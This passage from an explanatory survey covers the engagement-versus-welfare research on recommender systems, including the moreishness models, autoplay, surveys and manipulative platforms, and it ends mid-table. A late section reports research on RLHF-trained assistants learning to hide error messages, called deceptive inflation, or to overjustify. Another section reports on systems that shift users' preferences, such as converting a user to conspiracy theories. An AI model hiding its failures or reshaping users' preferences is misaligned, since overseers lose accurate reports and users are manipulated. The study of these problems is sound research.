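| 20 | 35.0 | 0.7 |
| 30 | 55.0 | −5.7 |

When p is 0.5, an unusually long session probably means that Omar stayed interested, but when p is 0.9, it more often means that he was no longer interested but couldn't stop. At p = 0.9, his ratings rise with session length at first because the content is valuable, but fall once sessions last longer than about nine items.

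Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the general pattern depends on whether span or moreishness is greater.

- If q = p, wanted and unwanted items contribute equally to longer sessions, so an extra item adds v/2 − W on average. Utility rises with length only if v is more than twice W.
- If q > p, utility rises with length once sessions are long enough. If v is more than twice W, it rises from the start.
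- If q < p, utility falls with length once sessions are long enough. If v is less than twice W, it falls from the start.

These results compare sessions with the same p, q, v and W, but a platform will usually have answers from many different users. If enthusiasts have long sessions they enjoy and casual users have short ones they don't, satisfaction could rise with length across the whole group even if each person's longest sessions were their worst. Following the same people over many sessions would reduce this problem. Omar's rating may also miss harms he has not yet noticed, such as tiredness the next day.

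A platform could instead ask people how long they want to spend and compare the answer with how long they do spend. If Omar wants 5 items and watches 14, he watches 9 unwanted items, so p/(1 − p) = 9 and p = 0.9. This gives the platform a direct estimate of moreishness, but minimising the gap would be a mistake, because the gap is also zero for someone who never opens the app. When each item's value is 3 + p, Omar is best off with content that keeps him for 1.2 items more than he wants.

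Counting visitors can help even if the platform doesn't ask them anything. Suppose Priya sees the same content as Omar but has better things to do with her time, so her W is 1.5. The items she wants are worth 5 × 1.5 = 7.5 to her, and each unwanted item subtracts 1.5, so she quits if she expects more than 5 unwanted items. If the platform raises the number of unwanted items from 5 to 10, the average session among people who still visit rises from 10 items to 15, but total viewing falls from 20 items to 15 because Priya has left. Losing users while the remaining sessions get longer suggests that the platform has made its content more moreish.

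Total viewing is still an imperfect guide to welfare. It is highest when there are 5 unwanted items, but Omar's utility is then 5 and Priya's is 0. With no moreishness, their utilities would be 10 and 7.5.

### Autoplay, breaks and suggested videos

Interface features can change p without changing the videos. Autoplay starts the next video before the user has to choose it, so system 2 has fewer chances to take control. Suppose autoplay halves the probability that control returns to system 2 after each item. For gossip with p = 0.8, this raises p to 0.9 and the number of unwanted items from 4 to 9. For science videos with p = 0.1, it raises p to 0.55 and the number of unwanted items from 0.1 to 1.2.

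If autoplay lengthens gossip sessions much more than science sessions, the platform has some reason to think that gossip already tempted users to keep watching more than science did. This inference depends on knowing how autoplay affects users. Autoplay might instead lengthen sessions because people listen to some videos while cooking and find it inconvenient to touch the screen.

Links and embedded videos can draw in people who have decided to stay away. If p is 0.95, Omar expects 19 unwanted items and a utility of −9, so he never opens the app. But if he watches a video that a friend sends him, he bypasses system 2's decision to stay away and may remain on the app for a long time. The model can thus explain why someone who avoids a platform might spend hours on it after arriving by accident.

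Break reminders have the opposite effect to autoplay. Kleinberg and colleagues treat a break as an item with low value, low moreishness and high span, since it doesn't satisfy the user's wish for content. Suppose breaks replace one item in ten, take as long as an item, have no value or moreishness and never satisfy Omar's interest. Session lengths in the table include the breaks.

| Moreishness of the videos | Length without breaks | Utility without breaks | Length with breaks | Utility with breaks |
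|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 5.6 | 9.4 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 | 6.4 | 8.6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 | 9.8 | 5.2 |

Breaks help Omar a lot when the videos are very moreish, but otherwise they are a minor nuisance. If many people leave as soon as a break appears, this suggests that they had already finished and only system 1 was keeping them there. It could also mean that the break annoyed them.

The platform can also see how many people choose to add breaks to their feeds. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that if this number rises while the platform is optimising for engagement, the optimisation is probably making users worse off. This test works only for people who recognise the problem, since a naive Petra, who expects to stop on time, would not ask for a break.

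The number of suggested videos matters for a similar reason. In an extended version of the model, the user picks each new item from several previews, and any of them may catch system 1's attention. If each preview has a 20 per cent chance of doing so, five previews have a 67 per cent chance that at least one will. A longer list also gives system 2 a better choice, so some increase in length can be good for the user. Maximising engagement tends to produce a longer list than is best for the user, but Kleinberg and colleagues also found a case where it produces a shorter one. In that case, having more to choose from makes system 2 more selective about staying, so the user watches less but benefits more.

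Courts and regulators began to act against such features in 2026. In March, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case about features such as infinite scroll and autoplay, and a 20-year-old woman won $6 million (Los Angeles Times, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026). Meta appealed in July, and YouTube did the same within a week (AP, 2026). In February, the European Commission found preliminarily that these features can put TikTok's users into "autopilot mode", and called for effective screen-time breaks (Computer Weekly, *European Commission: TikTok's addictive design breaches EU law*). In a further preliminary finding in November, it said that TikTok should stop using viewing time to recommend videos (Chan, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*, 2026). TikTok rejects both findings, and the Commission had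 not made a final decision when it announced the second.

### How much depends on the assumptions

Kleinberg and colleagues do not estimate p, q or v for any real platform. Their results show what can happen if users resemble Omar. How well they apply to a real platform depends on how closely its users and service fit the assumptions.

The most important assumption is that only system 2's preferences count towards welfare. System 1 continues because it enjoys an item, but the utility formula leaves that enjoyment out. Suppose an evaluator valued Omar's pleasure from each unwanted item at 1.2 on average. Since his time is worth 1, unwanted items would then benefit him by an average of 0.2 each, and longer sessions would always be better. The platform would no longer be making a mistake, even though Omar's behaviour would be the same.

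Kleinberg and colleagues openly judge welfare by system 2's preferences, much as users of the long-run criterion do by setting β to 1. Many people would agree with them about someone who scrolls until three in the morning and regrets it. They are less clearly right about someone who planned to read after a hard day but watched silly videos instead. Bernheim and Rangel's criterion, which counts every choice, might not rank the reading against the videos at all.

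The model also assumes that system 2's interest ends suddenly. In an alternative version, each item is worth a fixed fraction of the one before, so interest fades gradually. The results are broadly similar, but the user can now also defend against moreish content by leaving early. Suppose the first item is worth 3 and each later one is worth 80 per cent of the one before. When p rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the average session shrinks from 6 items to 5.5, because Omar is more worried about getting stuck and decides to leave one item sooner. In this version, shorter sessions can mean that content has become more moreish, which makes session length even harder to interpret.

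In the basic model, each item is independent of the last, and the feed doesn't adapt to what Omar watches. Kleinberg and colleagues defend a fixed p by arguing that even an overlong session uses only a small part of a platform's library. But within minutes, a recommendation system may start finding more of whatever held the user's attention. The European Commission criticised this behaviour in November.

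The effect could be large. Suppose p is 0.5 until Omar watches his first unwanted item, and the feed then adapts and raises it to 0.9. He has a 50 per cent chance of watching one unwanted item, and if he does, he can expect to watch 9 more. On average he watches 0.5 × 10 = 5 unwanted items, compared with 1 if p had stayed at 0.5, so his utility falls from 9 to 5. An adaptive feed also gives users a reason to influence it by changing what they watch. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) gives the example of someone who wants calm music for work but gets whatever keeps autoplay running longest.

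Past visits don't change what Omar wants either, which distinguishes moreishness from addiction as Becker and Murphy described it and from the habits observed in the phone experiment. If today's unwanted videos strengthen tomorrow's desire to watch, the utility of a single session understates the harm.

Finally, Omar has to know what a visit is worth. He needn't know p, q or v separately, and someone who has used an app for months may have learned that it usually leaves him feeling worse. But only his decision to quit keeps his utility from falling below zero. If he expected to leave as soon as he had seen enough, he would think every visit was worth 10 and would keep coming back however moreish the content became. At p = 0.95, he would lose 9 each time.

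Users who partly foresee their temptation can still be harmed. Participants in *Digital Addiction* seem to have foreseen about three-quarters of theirs. If Omar foresaw three-quarters of his unwanted items, he would keep visiting until there were more than 13 of them. Just before he quit, his sessions would last about 18 items, and each session would leave him 3.3 worse off than if he had not opened the app.

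## Separating value from engagement in platform data

The satisfaction surveys that Kleinberg and colleagues suggested can indicate when longer sessions are the wrong target for a platform. Other researchers have tried to estimate the value of individual items or sessions from an extra signal, such as a rating, the timing of the next visit or a click on a "see less often" button. In every case, the platform also has to assume how the signal relates to value.

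### Comparing choices with ratings

Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, give each item two numbers for each user. Enrichment is the item's lasting value to the user, and temptation is its immediate pull on the user's choice. When several options are available, the user picks the one with the highest choice score:

choice score = c × enrichment + (1 − c) × temptation

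After watching, the user gives a rating that depends on a similar score:

rating score = r × enrichment + (1 − r) × temptation

The weights c and r lie between 0 and 1. Anwar and colleagues assume that r is greater than c, because people usually reflect more when they rate something than when they choose it. Suppose c is 0.3 and r is 0.8.

| Item | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score | Rating score |
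|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (celebrity gossip) | 2 | 8 | 6.2 | 3.2 |
| B (science video) | 7 | 3 | 4.2 | 6.2 |

The user chooses A but would rate B higher. A platform that knows the weights and both scores has two equations for each item and two unknowns, so it can work out the enrichment:

enrichment = [(1 − c) × rating score − (1 − r) × choice score] / (r − c)

For A, this is (0.7 × 3.2 − 0.2 × 6.2)/0.5 = 2, and the same calculation gives 7 for B. If c and r were equal, the two scores would be identical, so the ratings would add no information.

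Platforms do not know the weights, and wrong estimates of them can reverse the ranking of items by enrichment. Suppose a drama has enrichment 6 and temptation 9, while a lecture has enrichment 5 and temptation 2. If r is 0.8 but the platform assumes 0.6, it will estimate the drama's enrichment at 4.6 and the lecture's at 6.4. It will attribute too much of the drama's high rating to temptation and recommend the lecture.

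Anwar and colleagues therefore estimate the weights from the choices and ratings of many users, along with the numbers that describe items and users. They assume that a few numbers can describe each item and each person's tastes. In their simulation, the 250,000 enrichment values for 1,000 users and 250 items all follow from 2,750 numbers, three for each item and two for each user. An algorithm searches for numbers and weights that reproduce the ratings and give the options people chose higher scores than the ones they turned down. This rules out many explanations that would fit one person's scores, but Anwar and colleagues test the estimator by simulation and do not prove that only one set of weights fits.

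They suggest that platforms could let new users choose between this kind of recommender and one optimized for engagement, and argue that the reflective self would always choose the first. A naive user might not, just as a naive Petra sees no use for a lock.

### What the user would otherwise be doing

Recommending the most enriching item doesn't help if the user ignores it. One of the three researchers ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* as a first DVD from Netflix and returned it unwatched four months later. The researcher didn't watch the film until a 15-hour flight, when there was little else to do.

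The best recommendation therefore depends on the user's outside option. Suppose the user from the example could spend the evening gambling online (enrichment 0, temptation 8) or studying for an exam (enrichment 9, temptation 2). The last three columns show the user's resulting enrichment.

| Outside option | Its choice score | Platform recommends A | Platform recommends B | Platform recommends nothing |
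|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | 5.6 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Studying | 4.1 | 2 | 7 | 9 |

Gossip is the best recommendation for the gambler, because the science video isn't tempting enough to compete with gambling. The student is better off with no recommendation. In a model without temptation, an extra recommendation couldn't do harm, since the user could ignore it.

Anwar and colleagues consider a platform that knows everything except which outside option is currently available. They prove that in each round it should recommend the item with the highest expected enrichment, including what users get from the outside option if they turn the item down.

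Real platforms know much less than this. Anwar and colleagues propose asking users how enriching their other activities are on average, and assume that an alternative's enrichment is independent of its choice score. This assumption could mislead a platform. Suppose the user's alternative is gambling on half of all evenings and studying on the other half, so the outside option has an average enrichment of 4.5. If the platform recommends the science video, the user watches it instead of studying but still gambles on the other evenings, so the average falls to 0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × 0 = 3.5. But the formula uses 4.5 for the evenings when the user turns the video down, which gives 0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × 4.5 = 5.75, so the platform would recommend the video even though it makes the user worse off.

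In simulations, the method gave users more enrichment than recommendations based on clicks, ratings, enrichment alone or temptation alone. Engagement was a better guide than users' own ratings when the outside options were more tempting and less enriching than the platform's items, because recommendations based on clicks kept users away from those options.

Anwar and colleagues also used data from MovieLens, a website where people rate films. The data set contains 32 million ratings from about 201,000 users but doesn't record which films anyone was offered and turned down. For a sample of users, the researchers therefore treated each rating as the result of a choice, simulated the recommendations that the person might have seen at the time, and counted films outside their sample as outside options. They assumed that ratings on MovieLens equal enrichment. They then estimated each film's temptation,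 treated the estimates as the truth and simulated 50 rounds of viewing. Their method again gave users more enrichment than recommendations based on ratings or on choice scores.

The same model produced the simulated choices and scored the results, so the simulation shows only that the method works if the model is right. Nobody received the recommendations or said whether they were glad of them. Setting enrichment equal to the ratings also avoids the hardest part of the problem, finding out how much temptation affects ratings.

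A platform that can estimate value still has to decide when to recommend nothing. In *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, Uğurel and Yabe (2026) propose two rules for outings, where people bear the burden of travel even if they end up disappointed. The first allows a recommendation only if the person is sufficiently likely to gain from going. The second allows it only if the expected regret is small, where regret is the shortfall from the best available activity. If a restaurant is worth 8 and the trip there subtracts 5, the person gains 3, so the restaurant would pass the first test. But if a nearby café is worth 6 and the trip subtracts only 1, the person would gain 5 there, so choosing the restaurant means a regret of 2.

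The regret rule may be too strict for people who give in to temptation. The gambler's best alternative might be studying, but if they would otherwise gamble, a mediocre recommendation would still be an improvement. Uğurel and Yabe test their rules by simulation because nobody can observe what the same person would have experienced without the recommendation.

### How soon people come back

Most users never rate anything, but a platform can usually see when they return. In *System-2 Recommenders*, Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024) infer value from the timing of these visits. They reason that valuable content keeps bringing people back for a long time, while moreish content does so only briefly.

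In their model, a user opens the app at some basic rate, and each past session temporarily raises that rate. After time t, a session adds

m × f × exp(−f × t) + u × s × exp(−s × t)

to the rate. Here m is the average number of further visits that the session directly triggers through impulse, and u is the number it triggers through value. The effect of impulse fades at rate f and the effect of value at rate s. Agarwal and colleagues assume that f is greater than s.

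Suppose f is 4 per day and s is 1 per day. A gossip session has m = 0.4 and u = 0.1, and a science session has m = 0.1 and u = 0.4. The table shows how much each adds to the user's rate of visits, in visits per day.

| Time since the session | Gossip | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately afterwards | 1.70 | 0.80 |
| 1 day | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 2 days | 0.01 | 0.05 |

Each session directly triggers 0.5 further visits on average, so counting return visits would not distinguish the sessions. Looking at when those visits happen would, because most of the extra visits after the gossip come within hours.

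The values of m and u depend on what the user saw. The platform describes each session by the average features of its items, such as topic and length, and estimates how strongly each feature contributes to this user's impulsive and valuable visits. Agarwal and colleagues prove that the platform can identify all these quantities from the visits if the two effects fade at different rates and the content varies enough. A sum of two exponential curves with different rates can be split into its parts in only one way. If the rates are equal, the sum is a single exponential curve, and the platform can learn only the total of the two effects.

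The proof also requires that what the platform shows a user does not depend on the timing of their past visits. Real feeds probably violate this condition, because recommendation systems learn from past visits.

The researchers tested the method only on data they generated from their own model. Recommendations based on estimated value achieved the highest possible score, while those optimised for engagement scored about half as much, even when value and moreishness conflicted only slightly. The estimates became more accurate with more data, but one test used about a million sessions from a single simulated user. Someone who opened an app 20 times a day would need 140 years to produce that many. A platform could combine the records of similar users, but it would have to assume they value the same things.

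Even with unlimited data, the method can only distinguish an effect that fades quickly from one that fades slowly. Calling the slow effect value is an assumption, and habit is a strong reason to doubt it. In *Digital Addiction*, the payments' effect on people's habits lasted for weeks, and a return-visit model could wrongly count such lasting habits as value. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that they do not model long-term addictive use. They cite evidence that value and long-term return tend to go together, which gives some support to using the method for averages across many users. This evidence gives less support to using it for a particular user who visits daily out of habit, or for Rosa, who keeps returning because her classmates organise everything on the app.

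The method can also undervalue good content. If one video teaches Omar to fix his tap, he has no reason to come back for another. *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) models return visits differently, with interest declining with extended use. In that model, someone might stay away after a weekend of excellent videos because they have had enough for now.

A platform that uses return visits to estimate value should not try to maximise those visits. Agarwal and colleagues warn that a platform can increase its daily users by making every session so engaging that people return on impulse alone.

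### A button that says "see less often"

Some actions are much clearer evidence of what users value than others. In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) studied Twitter notifications, which users could reject by pressing "See less often". They assumed that nobody presses this button on a notification they value. They call the button press an anchor because its assumed relation to value lets them work out what other actions imply about value.

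Suppose that users press the button on 4 per cent of the notifications they don't value and on none of the ones they do value. If they press it on 0.28 per cent of the notifications they reply to, then they didn't value 7 per cent of those notifications (0.28/4). The probability that a user valued a notification they replied to is therefore 0.93.

This calculation can go badly wrong for clicks. People often click on a notification to see what it is before they reject it, so they press the button more often after clicking. Suppose they press it on 2.8 per cent of the notifications they click. Dividing by 4 per cent suggests that 70 per cent of these had no value, so a click looks like a bad sign. But if they press it on 8 per cent of the clicked notifications they don't value, the correct figure is 2.8/8, or 35 per cent, and a click is a fairly good sign.

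The researchers found this problem in three days of data from millions of Twitter users. The table shows their estimates of the probability that a user valued a notification, given what the user did.

| Action | Ignoring that people look before rejecting | Allowing for it |
|---|---|---|
| Clicking on the notification | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| Watching a video | 0.25 | 0.77 |
| Following a link | 0.32 | 0.84 |
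| Replying | 0.57 | 0.93 |
| Lingering for more than 12 seconds | 0.25 | 0.95 |

These numbers assume that half of all notifications were valued, so they indicate which actions are stronger evidence of value, not how many notifications people valued. The method can also learn from combinations of actions. When heavy use of the app followed opening a notification from the phone's home screen, the estimated probability that the user valued the notification was 0.91, compared with 0.64 when it followed clicking on one inside the app. This difference makes sense because someone already using the app might have stayed anyway.

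To allow for clicks, the researchers needed to know how often people click on notifications they value and on ones they don't. They estimated these rates by comparing notifications that Twitter had sent at random with ones its algorithm had chosen. They assumed that users valued none of the random ones and half of the chosen ones. For example, if people clicked on 2 per cent of the random notifications and 5 per cent of the chosen ones, they must have clicked on 8 per cent of those they valued, since half of 8 plus half of 2 is 5.

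But an algorithm trained to attract clicks may get more of them without offering more value, as Milli, Belli and Hardt point out. The calculation would then count successful clickbait as valuable, so the estimate of value would partly reflect the engagement it was supposed to correct for.

The results also look more convincing than they are. The researchers tested whether the model's estimates matched their expectations about which actions indicate value, and an earlier version of the model failed this test. They had good reason to change it, because the data showed that people often click before rejecting. Still, a match is weaker evidence once they have revised the model to achieve it. They recommend comparing the estimates with users' survey answers but do not report having done so.

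By this estimate, lingering for 12 seconds is slightly better evidence of value than writing a reply. This may be right, since people sometimes reply in anger. But people also linger on things they wish they could ignore, and the anchor, a "see less often" button, would not reveal this. At midnight, Omar doesn't ask to see less of the gossip that is keeping him awake, because his impulsive side wants the next item. The button identifies content that people reject in the moment, so it may miss the content they find hardest to resist.

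A positive anchor has problems too. Milli, Belli and Hardt considered using Twitter's "favourite" button as one, but people also pressed it to bookmark a tweet or end a conversation.

### Asking about individual tweets

A platform can ask people directly which items they want, rather than infer this from the buttons they press. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) did this in an audit of Twitter, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. Around that time, Twitter ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including replying and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes.

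The researchers recruited 806 American users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets in each person's personalised timeline while hiding them from view. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about all these tweets in random order, including whether they wanted to see tweets like each one when they used Twitter.

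Following an account is a fairly deliberate choice, so comparing the tweets the algorithm selected with the most recent tweets helps separate the algorithm's influence from the user's own decisions. The table shows how the two sets differed.

| Outcome | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Sadness expressed in the tweet | +0.22 |
| Anxiety expressed in the tweet | +0.23 |
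| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about their political opponents | −0.17 |

Randomised experiments at Twitter had already found that people spend more time on the platform when they have the personalised timeline. Yet participants did not prefer the political tweets the algorithm selected. An observer would therefore reach different conclusions about political content from viewing time than from users' answers.

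This finding concerns only political tweets, so it does not show that people disliked the personalised timeline as a whole. Readers reported more happiness with the algorithm's selection, as the researchers had expected. They also reported more anger, sadness and anxiety, which the researchers had expected to decrease.

The audit cannot establish that the angry tweets appealed to impulse. Someone who follows politics closely might think it important to know what makes people angry and still say in a survey that they would like a calmer timeline. The survey also asked about hostility and negative emotions, which may have drawn participants' attention to features they would otherwise have cared about less.

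Milli, Carroll and colleagues then built an alternative timeline from the tweets that each user said they valued most. It contained less anger, partisanship and hostility towards political opponents. But it may also have contained more tweets that agreed with the user's views, so stated preferences may have biases of their own. This part of the study was exploratory, and nobody used the alternative timeline.

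Questions about individual tweets also don't measure how much time people want to spend on the platform. Omar might truthfully say that he likes each of 14 videos and still wish he had stopped after five.

### Ranking by survey answers

According to Anwar and colleagues, Tom Cunningham and co-authors propose using surveys about individual items in their paper *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024). Because survey answers are scarce, a platform that wants to rank by them could train a model to predict how everyone else would have answered.

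The people who answer a survey may differ from those who don't. Suppose 1,000 people watch a gossip video, and 300 are glad they did while 700 regret it. If 20 per cent of the glad viewers answer a survey but only 5 per cent of the others do, the platform receives 60 favourable answers and 35 unfavourable ones. It would conclude that 63 per cent of viewers were glad they watched, when only 30 per cent were. Surveying more people would not correct the error if the response rates stayed the same.

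Platforms can partly correct for survey nonresponse by giving more weight to answers from groups that rarely respond, such as people who use the app late at night. But the correction works only if those who answer resemble the rest of their group. If regret makes people close the survey, weighting by age and time of day won't fully correct the bias. A platform could pay a random sample of users enough that nearly all of them respond, and use their answers to check the results of the regular survey.

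Some people also rate items according to who they would like to be. Suppose a documentary has enrichment 5 and temptation 1, but a user gives it a rating score of 8 because they want to be someone who enjoys documentaries. In Anwar and colleagues' model, the rating score always lies between an item's enrichment and its temptation, so no weights on the two could produce an 8. The platform would probably overestimate how enriching the documentary was.

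Asking people about something they have watched, instead of what they would like to see, may help because they can judge an actual experience. But people who have just sat through a long documentary may not want to admit they were bored, and users who know their answers affect the feed may answer strategically.

Researchers can also change the feed and ask people about their experience. Northwestern University (2026) describes an experiment with three versions of a social media feed. One imitated the engagement-based ranking of large platforms, one showed the most recent posts first, and one reduced the influence of extreme users. The third gave lower priority to very frequent posters, showed fewer toxic posts and favoured constructive conversations. The researchers analysed about 20 million posts over two months and surveyed participants every week.

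In one study, diversifying the feed reduced exposure to toxic content without making the platform less enjoyable. This is more direct evidence than a simulation, because people used the feeds for weeks and then judged them. But each weekly answer covers hundreds of posts, so it cannot show which posts were valuable.

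## When the platform shapes what its users believe

Nora bought a herbal remedy because she wrongly thought it worked half the time. An analyst who knew what she believed could correct for the mistake, but Nora may have got her belief from the same platform that is trying to infer her preferences.

Suppose 1,000 people have posted videos about the remedy, which cured 50 of them and did nothing for the other 950. People watch stories of recovery for longer, so a feed that ranks by viewing time shows Nora all 50 cures and only 50 of the failures. She assumes these videos are typical and concludes that the remedy works half the time. A cure is worth 10 to her, so she will pay up to 5. The platform records that she watches the videos and buys the remedy, and recommends more of the same. If it had shown her a random selection, she would have put the chance of a cure at about 0.05 and paid no more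 than 0.5.

Her preferences are the same in both cases, but she will pay ten times as much under the first ranking. An observer who takes that price as a measure of her preferences is mostly measuring the effect of the ranking. The error can also grow if the platform responds to her purchase by hiding more of the failures. Once four videos in five show a cure, she will pay up to 8, and her records will look as though she has become keener on the remedy. A platform that tested the first ranking against a random selection would find that the ranking sells more, and would probably adopt it.

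Nora is wrong about an item, but users can also be wrong about the alternatives, the world or their own use, and experience corrects some of these mistakes faster than others. Someone who clicks on a misleading thumbnail finds out within a minute, but someone who wrongly thinks a rival service is worse may never try it, like the Google users who underrated Bing. A viewer whose feed is full of burglary stories may overestimate crime and want more videos about locks, which will not correct the estimate. People can also misjudge how long they will stay once they open an app, especially if autoplay gives them no natural point to check the time.

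### Coming back at a loss

In Kleinberg and colleagues' session model, users are protected mainly because they stay away if a visit would leave them worse off. Users who misjudge their own use lose this protection. The figures here are an illustration based on the model's formulas, not a result from the paper.

Suppose Omar's time, the value of the videos and his interest in them are as before (W = 1, v = 3 and q = 0.8). If he thinks moreishness is 0.5 when it is 0.95, he expects sessions of 6 items that leave him 9 better off, but gets sessions of 24 items that leave him 9 worse off. He decides whether to visit based on what he expects, so he keeps coming.

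If Omar's beliefs were correct, his return would show that moreishness was at most 10/11, since he would otherwise have quit. If his beliefs may be wrong, his return shows only that he believes moreishness is at most 10/11. A platform that maximises session length has no reason to stop at that level. At 0.99, his sessions would average 104 items and each session would leave him 89 worse off, while he still expected to gain 9.

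Even if Omar notices that his visits last 24 items instead of 6, he could put the extra length down to how much he likes the videos. Session lengths would have exactly the same distribution if moreishness were 0.8 and he wanted 20 items on average, and each visit would then be worth 36. If he takes his long evenings as proof that he loves the videos, tracking his time will not correct that belief. He would have to notice how he feels afterwards and connect it with the app.

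Real users may estimate their use more accurately than this. Participants in *Digital Addiction* underestimated theirs by about 4 per cent, but they had just seen their recent average. A usage report may therefore correct much of people's error about how long they spend on a platform, but it cannot show which of those minutes they wanted to spend there.

### Products that look better than they are

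A platform can learn which false impressions will last. *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2024) studies a platform that offers a user one product at a time. Each product is either good (worth 1) or bad (worth 0). The user eventually gets bad news about a bad product but never about a good one. If a bad product is "glossy", something about it hides its faults for a while and delays the bad news. One of the paper's examples is a mobile game with impressive graphics and easy early levels.

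The user knows that some products are glossy but cannot tell which ones. The platform can, because it has seen how similar people reacted. In the model, the platform charges exactly what the user believes the product is worth.

Suppose the user gives every product a 50 per cent chance of being good, and 40 per cent of bad products are glossy. If a product isn't glossy, the platform knows that the product's chance of being good is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6), or 62.5 per cent. The table covers the case where gloss never wears off.

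| Product | Chance that it is good | Price at first | Price after long use without bad news | Chance that bad news ends the sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glossy | 0% | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0% |
| Not glossy | 62.5% | 0.50 | 0.71 | 37.5% |

The user's belief rises in the same way for both products because a lack of bad news is normally a good sign. The platform earns more from the glossy product, which never disappoints anyone, and the user ends up paying 0.71 for something worthless. An observer who took the rising price as evidence of growing satisfaction would conclude the opposite of the truth.

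If gloss wears off quickly, the glossy product is certain to fail soon, so the platform earns more by offering the other one, and its data help the user avoid bad products. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that a better-informed platform makes users better off when gloss is short-lived and worse off when it is long-lived, compared with a platform that knows no more than the user. The better-informed platform earns higher profits in both cases.

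A wider choice of products can make things worse. In the example, each product has a 20 per cent chance of being bad and glossy. A platform with 5 products has a 67 per cent chance of having at least one of these, and a platform with 10 has an 89 per cent chance. If gloss lasts long enough and the products seem about equally promising to the user, the platform will offer a glossy one whenever it can.

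This manipulation depends on users not realising what the platform knows. A fully rational user could treat any offer other than the most promising product as a sign of manipulation, and the platform could not then exploit its information. Acemoglu and colleagues think it more realistic to assume that most people do not understand what platforms can infer. They suggest limits on data collection, clearer information about how platforms use data, and support for new competitors. Their paper is theoretical, so it does not measure how long gloss lasts on any real service. The model also assumes that users never directly observe the benefit they get, which is more realistic for a health supplement than for a film.

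### Judging work that one only partly sees

Developers commonly train AI assistants by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare an assistant's responses and the developer trains it to produce the kind they prefer. These people often see only part of what the assistant did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyses what happens when they have to guess the rest.

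In their model, someone who sees a record of the assistant's work considers everything that could have produced it. The record's apparent value is the sum of

believed probability of what happened × its value to the person

over all the possibilities. People usually prefer the record with the higher apparent value, with some random error. Standard RLHF treats their answers as if they had seen everything, so it trains the assistant to maximise apparent value.

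Lang and colleagues give the example of an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages. Suppose an attempted installation succeeds half the time, and a success is worth 6. A failure with a visible error is worth −4, a failure with a hidden error is worth −6 because it is harder to repair, and not trying is worth 0. These values are invented for illustration. If the log is blank, the user thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the assistant hid a failure and an 80 per cent chance that it did not try. A blank log therefore appears to the user to be worth 0.2 × −6 = −1.2.

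| What the assistant does | True average value | Average apparent value |
|---|---|---|
| Does not try | 0 | −1.2 |
| Tries and shows any error | 1 | 1 |
| Tries and hides any error | 0 | 2.4 |

Training on this user's feedback would teach the assistant to hide errors. A more suspicious user would prevent this by assuming that more than two-thirds of blank logs conceal a failure.

But suspicion can cause a different problem. If an assistant normally reports only errors, a blank log means that the installation worked. A user who doubts this may reward the assistant for printing a long account of every success. Lang and colleagues compare this to a student who spends a whole meeting proving to a supervisor how hard they worked, leaving no time to discuss what to do next. They call this overjustification, and they call hiding errors deceptive inflation. They prove that if each course of events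 always produces the same record, and no truly optimal behaviour looks best to the user, training on apparent value leads to at least one of these two faults.

Modelling the user's beliefs correctly helps but may not be enough. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant was ready to hide errors. If the user thinks these two cases are equally likely and the feedback implies an average value of 6, both could be worth 6, or one could be worth 2 and the other 10. A system that inferred the wrong values could still learn to hide errors.

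Lang and colleagues tested four versions of their examples with simulated feedback. Standard RLHF never found the best behaviour, while a method given the simulated person's beliefs found it in three versions. They attribute one of these successes to luck, because the feedback did not determine which values were correct.

A person who knew exactly how the assistant behaves and reasoned perfectly about it would not have this problem, because they could estimate its average performance without looking at any records. Such a person is unrealistic, as is the fully rational shopper who would defeat the platform in Acemoglu and colleagues' model. In both cases, the harm arises because people don't fully account for how the system selected what they see.

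### Preferences that the system can change

There is a definite way to correct a false belief about an installation, but it is less clear what to do when a system changes what someone wants. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models a person whose "cognitive state" includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change this state, and the person would score those actions differently in each state.

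Their example is Bob, who initially scores exposure to conspiracy theories at −100. The first exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then scores each further exposure at +100. A recommender that adds up the score Bob gives at each step therefore gets a positive total from converting him over three or more steps. The original Bob would never want to see this content, even if he had become a conspiracy theorist, while the converted Bob would always want to see it. Someone who knew all these scores would still have to decide which ones to use.

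Carroll and colleagues note that a different story with the same scores can make the influence seem desirable. For example, the system might introduce Bob to a difficult style of music that he dislikes at first and then loves. The scores alone therefore cannot show whether the change was good for him. Zhu reached a similar conclusion about brain data and welfare criteria.

The two stories probably feel different because conspiracy theories are usually false. If Bob wants more of this content because he now believes something untrue, an observer can ask what he would want if he knew the truth and discount his new scores accordingly. There is no equivalent test for the music. The model combines beliefs and preferences in a single state, so it makes the conspiracy case look as hard as the music case.

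Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might give the system and find a flaw in each.

| Whose evaluation counts | Main flaw |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | Rewards the system for making the person easier to satisfy |
| The person at the end | Permits any influence that the person ends up approving of |
| The person at the start | Can lock in early preferences, even ones the person would have outgrown |
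| The person as they would have developed without the system | Gives up on helping them develop better preferences, and can still cause unwanted influence |
| The person at each moment, if the system leaves their development unchanged | May permit almost no useful action |
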